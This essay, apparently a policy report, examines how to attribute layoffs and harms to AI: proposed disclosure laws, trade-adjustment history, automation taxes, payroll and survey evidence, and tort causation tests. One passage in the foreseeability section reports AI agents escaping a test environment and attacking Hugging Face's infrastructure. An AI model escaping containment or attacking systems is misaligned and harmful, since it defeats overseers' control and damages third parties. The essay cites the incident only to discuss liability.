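Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026. In *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, 2026), Horsford complains that too many companies use AI "as cover to push workers out". If he is right, those companies are blaming AI for layoffs it did not cause, the opposite of what critics suspect in New York. A report that relied on employers' explanations would then wrongly count those layoffs as displacement by AI.

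The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would have employers disclose on the federal layoff notice when AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate the percentage of jobs lost to it, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes the same test in another proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The PREPARE Act would also give the Labor Department 300 days to issue guidance on how to judge AI's role. That guidance could matter more than the choice between "substantial factor" and "substantially due to", because it might cover how employers should attribute layoffs when they adopt AI during a recession.

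### Dismissals in China

American employers can usually lay people off without giving a legal reason, so citing AI gives them no legal advantage. Chinese employers need a legally recognized reason, and some have argued that AI provides one. China's Labor Contract Law allows a dismissal if a major change in objective circumstances has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The employer must pay severance and give either 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay.

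In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities publicized an arbitration case about a man who had collected map data for a technology company. The company had switched to automated collection, closed his unit and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an unforeseeable outside event. A court in Hangzhou ruled similarly in 2026 in the case of a quality-control supervisor who had refused a lower-paid position after AI took over much of the work.

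In both cases the employer said that AI had replaced the worker, so the tribunal did not have to estimate what would have happened without AI. The dispute was about who should bear the cost of that choice. The employers' admissions made these cases much easier to decide than ones where displacement is contested, but the rulings may make such admissions rarer. An employer that knows the AI argument will fail has reason to cite poor performance or falling sales instead, and a tribunal would then have to work out the real cause.

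### What happened when the cause was imports

The longest American experiment with this kind of trigger is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and extended income support to workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Congress created it in 1962 with a strict causal test. Increased imports had to be the major factor in the job losses, and the increase had to result in major part from American tariff concessions. Officials approved no groups of workers in the first seven years.

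In 1974, Congress replaced this with a test of whether imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, which the law defined as being an important cause, though not necessarily the most important one. By 1980, about half a million workers a year were receiving benefits. Congress had also dropped the link to tariff concessions, and the car industry was in a slump, so the new wording was only part of the reason. But the first seven years show that a demanding causal test can leave a program with almost no recipients.

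To apply for help, a group of workers or their union petitioned the Labor Department, which assigned an investigator. The investigator collected figures on the company's sales, production and employment, and often surveyed its main customers to find out whether they had switched to imports. Suppose a shirt factory's sales had fallen by a third. If its customers had bought more foreign shirts, the investigator could conclude that imports had contributed importantly. If they had bought fewer shirts overall, the petition would probably fail.

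An approval covered everyone laid off from the affected group during a set period. No individual had to prove that imports had caused their own layoff, which the investigator could hardly have determined. Some recipients would have lost their jobs even without the imports, but Congress accepted that so that officials could decide cases within weeks.

Even with decades of practice, investigators did not apply the test consistently. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied about 300,000 workers in a 2018 paper, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* The department assigned cases to investigators largely without regard to the merits of each case, yet some investigators approved petitions considerably more often than others, so similar layoffs could get different decisions.

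Hyman used this variation to measure the program's effect. For borderline groups, the choice of investigator worked much like random assignment, so later differences in earnings can be attributed to the program. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years. This estimate applies to borderline cases, in which a different investigator might have decided differently, so a worker could miss out on about that much because of which investigator handled the case.

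A program for AI would probably produce more borderline cases. An investigator looking into imports could check trade statistics and ask a factory's customers, who had little stake in the outcome. When a company replaces people with software, most of the evidence is inside the company, and customers may not know whether a person or a chatbot answered them. The investigator could examine software contracts, planning documents and the amount of work done before and after the layoffs, but nearly all of this would come from the employer. Even during the import program, the Court of International Trade returned cases to the department because investigators had relied on employers' statements without checking them.

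The import program stopped accepting new groups in July 2022, when its authorization lapsed. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would commission a study of a similar program for AI, using lessons from the old one. The researchers would consider what "thresholds of evidence" are appropriate, whether workers should petition alone or in groups, and whether the department could give preliminary approval before finishing its investigation. Preliminary approval would help people who cannot wait months for retraining, though some would receive benefits and later turn out not to qualify. The study would also examine whether pilot programs could assign help at random, which would show how well the help works but not whether AI had caused the layoffs.

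### Taxes on automation

Taxing employers for automation raises the same causal problem. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists four taxes that employers would pay: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labor and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. These taxes require very different amounts of evidence. To apply New York's proposed 2% surcharge, the state would have to determine how many workers AI had displaced. A tax on every layoff would require only a count of layoffs, but it would also penalize a restaurant that laid off staff after losing customers in a recession.

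Taxing labor and capital more equally does not require tax authorities to determine why a company bought software or whether it replaced workers. *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) summarizes research by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. The effective tax rate in the United States is 25.5% on labor and 5% on software and equipment, so a company can save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no better at the job. In the economists' model, the best rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital, and adopting them would raise employment by 4%.

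The same economists also modeled a tax on automation itself, for use while the present rates remain. The best rate was 10.15%, at which a company would automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10.15%. If a worker does a task for $100, an untaxed company would buy a machine that does it for $95. Under the tax, it would buy the machine only if the machine did the task for less than $89.85. The tax would discourage automation that displaces people while saving very little, but not automation that makes a company much more productive.

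In the model, this tax raises employment by 1.14%. But the model assumes that the tasks people would otherwise have done are known, and a real tax office would have to identify them. That might be possible for a robot that takes over one station on an assembly line, but it would be much harder for a language model that drafts some of the emails of 500 employees. The analysis also dates from 2020, before companies used language models widely, so the exact rate is less informative than the comparison between the two kinds of tax. Changing the general tax rates on labor and capital is cruder but far easier to administer.

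### Help that depends on the unemployment rate

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced in October 2026, would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Because the trigger is an outcome, unemployed workers would not have to show that AI caused their job loss, and no employer or investigator would have to give an opinion on the cause.

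The United States has long experience with such triggers. Its Extended Benefits program, created in 1970, adds weeks of unemployment payments in states where unemployment is both high and rising. Under one version of the test, a state's average unemployment rate over three months must be at least 6.5%, and at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years. Officials can apply this test quickly, but in a long slump unemployment can remain high without rising further, and the extra payments then stop. In 2010, Congress let states compare the rate with the rate three years earlier to prevent this.

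The main argument for outcome triggers is that people need help whatever the reason for their layoff. If a chatbot replaces one accountant and another loses her job in a bank failure the same week, both still have to pay rent. Under a rule based on attribution, the first might receive two years of retraining and the second nothing. The program would also spend money deciding who qualifies and handling appeals from people it turned down. Hyman's results suggest that some of those decisions would depend on who made them.

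Supporters of attribution can reply that an outcome trigger may miss the people it was meant to help. The American labor force has roughly 170 million people, so even if none of the 142,393 workers whose layoffs employers blamed on AI in 2026 had found another job, they would have added less than 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate. A whole occupation could disappear without setting off a national trigger, particularly if other industries were hiring. The workers who lost those jobs might still need retraining more than most, because their skills would no longer be in demand.

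Triggers set for smaller areas would catch some of these cases. If 10,000 call-center workers lost their jobs in a region with a labor force of 500,000, the region's unemployment rate could rise by two percentage points while the national rate barely changed. A regional trigger would respond without anyone having to establish the cause. It would not help if the 10,000 workers were spread across the country.

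Attribution is also better for deciding who pays. A company that saves money by replacing its staff may reasonably owe them something, and a charge for replacing them gives it a reason to retrain them instead. An outcome trigger gives a single employer no such reason, because its layoffs hardly change the national unemployment rate. It can also charge the wrong companies. Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, for example, would raise AI companies' taxes even if an oil shock had caused the unemployment.

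The Office of Rep. Greg Casar justifies the rising rate by the need for jobs, not by AI companies' responsibility for job losses. The revenue would pay for a Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, and could grow as more people needed work. This is a good reason to spend more in a recession, but it doesn't explain why AI companies in particular should pay for a recession they didn't cause, unless they owe a general contribution as other large taxpayers do.

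Casar's bill also requires attribution in its clause on open-weight models. Most AI companies would owe the tax however customers used their products, but nobody sells the tokens when a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers. That company would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, so a university running a model for research would presumably be exempt.

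The tax's effect is less clear for a hospital that uses an open-weight model to write up patient notes. The hospital might dismiss its typists, stop paying doctors overtime, or treat more patients with the same staff. If it got busier, it might also hire more nurses, so its workforce costs could rise even though the model saved labor. A tax inspector would have to estimate what the hospital would have spent on staff without the model. If the hospital bought the same service from a large AI company, that company would owe the tax whether or not the hospital dismissed its typists.

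## What labor economics can attribute to AI

Nobody can observe the labor market as it would have been without AI, so labor economists usually compare jobs that AI could do much of with jobs it can barely do. In a large set of American payroll records, employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. In Denmark, researchers who linked surveys of chatbot use to government records found no effect on earnings or hours. Neither result shows how many jobs AI has eliminated nationwide.

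### Ranking, comparing and subtracting

Economists usually begin by ranking occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of their work AI could do or assist with. For one widely used ranking, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks in a US government database of occupations. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software built around it to do so. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks would score 0.5 if four tasks counted in full and two counted half.

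A high score means that AI could do the work, whether or not any employer uses it. Other rankings measure use. Anthropic's index, for example, tracks the tasks that people bring to its model Claude. This is closer to what happens in offices, but it leaves out use of other companies' models.

The next step is to compare employment in the most exposed occupations before and after AI arrived. That change includes the effect of AI along with everything else that happened in those years, so economists subtract the change in less exposed occupations over the same period. The method is called difference-in-differences:

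effect = (E₁ − E₀) − (L₁ − L₀)

E is employment in the exposed occupations and L is employment in the less exposed ones. The subscript 0 marks the period before AI and 1 the period after.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made this kind of comparison with records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. With employment in each group set to 100 at the start, the calculation is

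(89 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −21

The exposed group's 89 is 21 percentage points, or 19%, below the 110 it would have reached by growing as fast as the other group. A law that applied when AI had reduced employment by 20% would therefore need to specify which measure it used.

### What the payroll records show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% over the period, and it rose by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap is confined to young workers; among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, much as it did in other jobs. This makes some rival explanations less likely, because a slump in demand for accounting, for example, should have hurt 45-year-old accountants as well as 24-year-old ones.

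The gap has also widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It is largest in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. The researchers found no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed in either group, but the records exclude bonuses and stock, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI is most likely to affect.

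The most important finding for the rules on layoff notices is that the gap came from a drop in hiring, which those notices do not record, rather than from more dismissals of young workers in exposed jobs. The rate at which these workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did in other occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and do not estimate the effect of AI. The calculation is simple, but treating its result as an effect of AI requires an assumption that no data can confirm.

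### Would the two groups have kept pace?

The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, employment in the exposed occupations would have changed at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. In the example, this assumption makes 110 the right estimate of Y(0), the outcome without the system. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, but they can check whether employment in the two groups moved together before AI arrived. If it did, the assumption is more plausible.

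In payroll records, young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed occupations early in the pandemic, when people could do much office work from home. They have since lost about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took the exposed group below where it had been in 2018 and 2019. The boom alone is a poor explanation for that further fall, because a return to normal should have ended at the earlier level. But the earlier swings show that these two groups can diverge a long way for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

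Interest rates are an obvious rival explanation, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that higher rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged. However, the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

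Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, but this does not fully explain the gap. The gap is about the same size when the researchers leave out computer occupations and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

Remote work and outsourcing are harder to rule out, because jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that a chatbot can help with or a company can move abroad. The gap also appears among bank tellers, file clerks, receptionists and others who can rarely work from home, so remote work can't be the only cause. But Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to the payroll records and still found a link.

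Education makes the most difference. The table shows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, in a sample of firms that ADP served from 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
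| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Whether to adjust for education depends on why it matters. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, employers had a reason unrelated to AI to hire fewer of them, and −9 is the better estimate. If AI is best at the textbook knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured, and −18 is better. We can't tell from the data which is right, because exposure and education overlap so much. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% graduates.

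Suppose a law paid for retraining once AI had reduced young workers' employment in exposed occupations by 10 points. The program would start under the first three rows but not the last two. A legislature could settle the matter by specifying the adjustments in the statute, but it would then be deciding a scientific dispute.

The source of the data matters even more. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The payroll records show 13.2 points over the same period. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain part of the difference. Young people may also have found similar jobs at firms outside ADP's sample, which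 consists mostly of larger companies.

The researchers have also revised their main measure. Their early versions emphasized declines of 13% and then 16%, from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. They now emphasize a 19% decline from a simpler measure, partly because it requires fewer modeling choices, and report that the older regression was more sensitive to changes in how they processed the data. Such revisions are normal in research, but if a law tied payments to the measure, each revision could start or stop payments to thousands of people.

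### Studies that found little or nothing

The Danish evidence points the other way. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked large surveys of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, workers reported benefits, and many had new tasks involving AI. Yet the difference-in-differences estimates for earnings and hours were close to zero for both individual workers and whole workplaces. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years. It found no effect even for heavy users, workplaces that had invested substantially, or early-career jobs.

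Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, so strict labor law is unlikely to explain why the Danish and American results differ. Timing may be part of it, since the American gap has continued to grow. The method may also matter. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, which is a more direct test than comparing occupations by what AI could do. But if AI reduced demand for a whole occupation, adopters and non-adopters might both hire less, and the comparison would show no effect. Non-adopters also become a less typical control group as more employers adopt chatbots.

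The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If clerks fell from 30% of workers to 27% and nurses rose from 20% to 23%, the mix would have changed by 3 points. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, which shares its authors with the lab's first report, described a labor market that was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The lab's October 14, 2026 analysis still found no clear employment signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

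This is good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence against a narrower effect. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and about 57% of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in 2022. A 21-point gap in that group amounts to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. A measure covering workers of all ages could easily miss it, especially if experienced workers in the same occupations were doing well. The occupational mix would also stay the same if AI shrank every occupation by the same proportion.

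Two papers from September 2026 seem to disagree about new graduates. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the majors most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a government survey from summer 2026 and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

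Both can be right, because a programmer who takes a job in a shop earns less but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's headline comparison also averages over all majors. If a fifth of graduates had an exposed major and their unemployment rose by 5 points, the rate for all graduates would rise by only 1 point, which a survey could miss. A trigger based on graduate unemployment might therefore never apply, while one based on the earnings of computer science graduates could apply already.

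*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, ranking them by actual use of Claude. It found that real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, mostly among low-paid service workers, with no detectable effect on employment. This is almost the reverse of the payroll study, in which jobs disappeared and pay held steady. The two studies used different data, periods and age groups, so neither result refutes the other. But together they are a reason not to write a trigger that assumes AI's effects will show up in one particular statistic.

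The newer studies have mostly widened the disagreement. The case for some effect on young Americans in exposed jobs is stronger than it was in 2025, because the gap kept growing after the pandemic boom faded and interest rates began to fall. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) also cites a Swedish study with similar results. How much of the gap is due to AI is still unresolved, and a court or agency that needed a single figure would have to choose among published estimates from near zero to about 20%.

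### Why a gap is not a total

Even if parallel trends held, the method would give only the difference between the more and less exposed groups, and AI may affect the less exposed group too. Young people who can't find work as programmers may become electricians, which raises employment in that group. Employment there will fall if people whose incomes have dropped eat out less and restaurants hire fewer waiters.

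Suppose each group started with 1,000 jobs, and the exposed group now has 890 and the other 1,100. The table shows three scenarios for what could have happened without AI, all consistent with these figures.

| Jobs in each group without AI | Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on less exposed jobs | Gap | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | −210 | 0 | −210 | −210 |
| 995 | −105 | +105 | −210 | 0 |
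| 1,150 | −260 | −50 | −210 | −310 |

A difference-in-differences study would find the same gap of 210 jobs in all three worlds. In the second world, AI has moved people between occupations but eliminated no jobs overall. In the third, the gap understates the loss by about a third. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affects both equally, including the part of AI's effect that they share.

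The payroll study gives some sense of whether AI reduced young workers' total employment or only shifted it between jobs. Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones, but total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds still fell by about 2% while every older group's grew. These figures don't identify AI's total effect, because nobody knows how much young people's employment would have grown without AI.

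Gains can also appear in types of work that a study does not examine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarizes a study which found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT came out, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. A researcher who looked only at writers would find a loss, and one who compared writers with programmers would find a gap larger than that loss.

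Estimating a national total from a gap requires an economic model of how people move between jobs, how prices fall and how customers spend what they save. Such models can be informative, but a government that used one would base legal duties on assumptions as much as on observations.

### Lessons from industrial robots

Research on robots shows how much local and national figures can differ. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They measured each zone's exposure to robots by which industries it had and how quickly those industries were adopting robots in Europe, where events in one American town would have no influence. Simply comparing zones with many robots to zones with few would not have isolated the robots' effect, because a booming car town might buy robots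 and hire people at the same time.

In the more exposed zones, each additional robot reduced local employment by about 6.6 jobs. The national loss was about 3.3 jobs per robot, because robots made goods cheaper and so benefited workers elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo needed an economic model to estimate the national loss from the local one. A law that added up the local losses would have overstated the national loss by a factor of about two.

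Within a single industry, automation can reduce employment at firms that don't automate, so a regulator who checks only the firms that do would miss the losses. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms in *Competing with Robots* (2020), of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The firms that bought robots expanded, and their employees' total hours rose by about 11% relative to other firms, while their competitors shrank. Overall employment fell by about 3.2% in industries where the share of employment at robot-using firms was 20 percentage points higher.

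Suppose one company in an industry of 10,000 workers adopts AI and grows from 1,000 employees to 1,100. It cuts its prices, and its competitors shrink from 9,000 employees to 8,640. The industry has lost 260 jobs. But a researcher who compared the adopter with its competitors would find 10% growth against a 4% decline, so AI would seem to have raised employment by 14 percentage points. The estimate has the wrong sign because AI also reduced employment at the competitors, which serve as the control group.

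A rule aimed at the adopter's own layoffs would also miss the layoffs at its competitors. The adopter dismissed nobody, so it would owe no notice or tax. The competitors laid people off because they lost customers, and they could truthfully report that they had automated nothing. They may not know that AI allowed their rival to lower its prices.

AI may not follow the French pattern exactly. Most small manufacturers never make the large investment a robot requires, but nearly any firm can subscribe to a chatbot, so adopters may not keep their advantage for long. Some evidence also suggests that firms adopting AI cut certain jobs themselves. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum used job advertisements to identify adopters and found that these firms reduced early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. That figure doesn't include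 any hiring or layoffs at competing firms.

Spending records have the same limit. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) estimates that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labor with about three cents of AI. The remaining 97 cents might go to shareholders, to customers through lower prices, or to new employees in other roles. Only the first is likely to leave fewer people in work, and a company's AI spending doesn't show which happened. According to the paper, its results do not show what happens to total employment.

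### Counts of announced layoffs

Because estimates are so uncertain, many people prefer a count of the layoffs that companies blame on AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 of these from May 2023 to October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out layoffs that companies didn't attribute to AI, hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies, and teams that shrank because nobody replaced the people who left.

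The payroll study found nearly all of its effect in those omissions, so the two measures hardly overlap. The 19% gap could be entirely additional to the 208,000, even if all of those are genuine, and the evidence for the gap would be unaffected if companies had invented the explanation for every one of them.

Goldman has also modeled AI's net effect, and as of June 2026 it estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers announced about 13,000 job cuts a month that they blamed on AI. The two figures are close, but they measure different things, so the second doesn't confirm the first. Goldman's estimate subtracts jobs gained and includes people whom companies never hired, while the employers' figure counts only announced cuts. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that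 in August Goldman described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

The monthly figures also swing too widely to reflect how AI is affecting jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the consulting firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted a record 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. In November, employers announced 75,321 cuts for all reasons (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and blamed AI for 28% of them (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026), or about 21,000, more than 16 times the October figure. AI's ability to replace people did not grow that much in a month, but a few large companies can dominate the count, and some announce reductions years in advance. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

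Even an honest layoff announcement can leave the cause unclear. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, observed in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. If a company dismisses 500 people to pay for data centers, AI has displaced them in the counterfactual sense, because they would have kept their jobs without it, but no software does their old work. A law about jobs that AI "replaced" would probably exclude these workers, while one about layoffs "due to" AI might include them.

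The same spending creates jobs. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction used for data centers is 319,000 higher than if it had followed the broader trend in construction since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure wouldn't show that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed, because the layoff figure is a count of announcements rather than an estimate against a baseline. Many of the construction jobs will also end when the buildings are finished, and few of the people who lost office jobs will have taken them.

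### From an occupation to a single job

Economists can best answer questions about large groups, such as young workers in a set of occupations. They can say whether employment in the group has fallen behind, by how much, and which rival explanations fit the data poorly. A trigger could use such an estimate if the law fixed the ranking of occupations, the comparison group, the data and the adjustments in advance. The trigger would then measure a gap that AI has probably contributed to, though most people would take "displaced by AI" to mean more than that. Small occupations are harder to assess because even national surveys include too few 23-year-old paralegals, for example, to tell a real decline from chance.

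Economists can also estimate AI's effect on employment by comparing regions, if they have enough of them. In the payroll records, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell most in the states where people use Claude most. This pattern fits an effect of AI, but it also fits a slump in the technology industry, which is concentrated in some of the same places. Acemoglu and Restrepo could separate the effect of robots from other causes because they had 722 areas to compare. Their estimate is an average over all those areas, so it does not show how many jobs robots eliminated in a particular city, such as Toledo, Ohio.

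The usual methods reveal little about AI's effect on employment at a single firm. An economist could predict the firm's employment from that of similar companies and compare the prediction with its actual employment. But if headcount at such companies commonly varies by 10% a year for ordinary reasons, a 5% cut after the firm bought an AI system would be well within normal variation. The similar companies might also be competitors that had lost customers to the firm, which would bias the prediction. Estimates across many firms can support a tax on an industry or a decision to investigate, but they can't establish what one employer would have done without AI.

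Labor economics cannot attribute the loss of a single job to AI, because an average effect does not identify the cause of any one layoff. When employers hire fewer people because of AI, there is no layoff to investigate. If the first row of the table of possible worlds is right, 210 more young people would have had jobs in exposed occupations without AI. Some of them now work elsewhere, some are studying and some are unemployed, and none can find out that they are among the 210.

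## Rules keyed to harm: how the law decides what caused it

An economist can work with averages, but a court has to decide whether AI harmed the particular person who is suing. In most civil cases, an American court asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50%. Statistics can often establish a minimum for this probability, but rarely a maximum. The result also depends on which causation test the court applies, especially if the user could have got the same help from another chatbot.

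### But for the model

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Causation, Truth, and the Law* (2008) gives the example of John Smith, who has cancer after exposure to the chemical TCE. A court would typically ask whether he would have developed the cancer without the exposure, so it has to infer his Y(0), in the notation used earlier.

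In a negligence case, Y(0) is the outcome if the defendant had taken reasonable care, which may differ from the outcome without the product. Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a toxin to a user who then poisons someone, and a careful developer would have trained it to refuse. The court compares what happened with a world in which the same chatbot refused and the user had to look elsewhere. Most uplift trials compare having a model with having none, so they don't measure the effect of the carelessness. If a careful version would still have answered the user's more innocent questions, the trial would probably overstate that effect.

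### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose two careless campers start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire is a but-for cause, because the house would have burned without it, so the owner would recover nothing under a but-for test. In a 1920 case about a railroad's fire, the Minnesota Supreme Court avoided this result by asking whether that fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. Other courts developed this idea into the substantial factor test, under which both campers are liable.

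The same reasoning would make both developers liable if an attacker got complete instructions from each of two chatbots. But under a marginal-risk rule, each developer could argue that its chatbot added nothing because the other was available.

The order of events can matter too. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) describe a soldier killed by machine gun fire ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, although he would have died almost immediately without it. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that gives a user instructions another chatbot would have given the next day. Courts generally treat whichever cause took effect first as the real one, though they may reduce the damages if the same loss was about to happen anyway.

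The substantial factor test is weak because it has no scale for measuring how much a cause contributed. If a model supplied one step of twenty, a jury has little guidance on whether that was substantial. California's standard jury instructions require more than a remote or trivial contribution. In ordinary cases, they also exclude conduct if the same harm would have happened without it, which brings back the but-for test. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a malpractice case, the highest court in Massachusetts abandoned the substantial factor test for most negligence cases, even those with several alleged causes. A legislature that borrows the phrase "substantial factor," as the sponsors of the AI Workforce PREPARE Act did for layoffs, also inherits the dispute over whether it is looser than "but for."

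Legal scholars have proposed a more exact test of causation, in which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Suppose an attack required laboratory equipment and instructions from either of two chatbots, and the attacker used both chatbots. The equipment and the first chatbot's instructions were enough together, but neither was enough alone, so the first chatbot is a cause, and so is the second by the same reasoning. This test handles duplicate causes well, but it counts tiny contributions as causes along with large ones.

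### Foreseeability and the person in between

Even a defendant who caused the harm is generally liable only if a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm. Frontier developers would find it hard to argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable, since their own safety frameworks describe one. Failing to look for the danger wouldn't excuse a company, because the standard is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

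Foreseeability can't distinguish between two sufficient causes. If both developers could have predicted the misuse, both meet the test, even if one gave help the attacker already had. If neither could have, neither is liable, even if one gave help that was available nowhere else.

Courts also ask whether another person's deliberate act came between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A hardware store that sells a kitchen knife is not normally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker's choice breaks the chain of causation. The main exception is conduct that is careless because someone might exploit it. A guard who leaves an armory unlocked can't avoid liability by pointing to the thief, and a developer that removes its AI system's weapons filters would be in a similar position.

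When several causes were each sufficient, this test usually treats every developer the same way. The attacker's decision comes after all of the chatbots' help, so it could excuse all the developers. If the exception applies, the decision excuses none of them, including a developer whose model only repeated what another model had already explained.

When an AI agent acts on its own, there may be no such person to blame. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack. No outsider chose to attack Hugging Face, and the law does not treat software as a person whose choice can break the chain of causation. Causation is therefore easier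 to establish when agents cause harm themselves than when they help people cause it.

### From relative risk to probability

Without direct evidence about an individual, a court may turn to statistics. The attributable fraction is the excess share of outcomes among the exposed:

attributable fraction = 1 − 1/RR

where RR is the relative risk. In the table, 10 of every 1,000 unexposed people suffer the harm.

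| Relative risk | Harmed per 1,000 exposed | Excess cases | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 25 | 15 | 60% |

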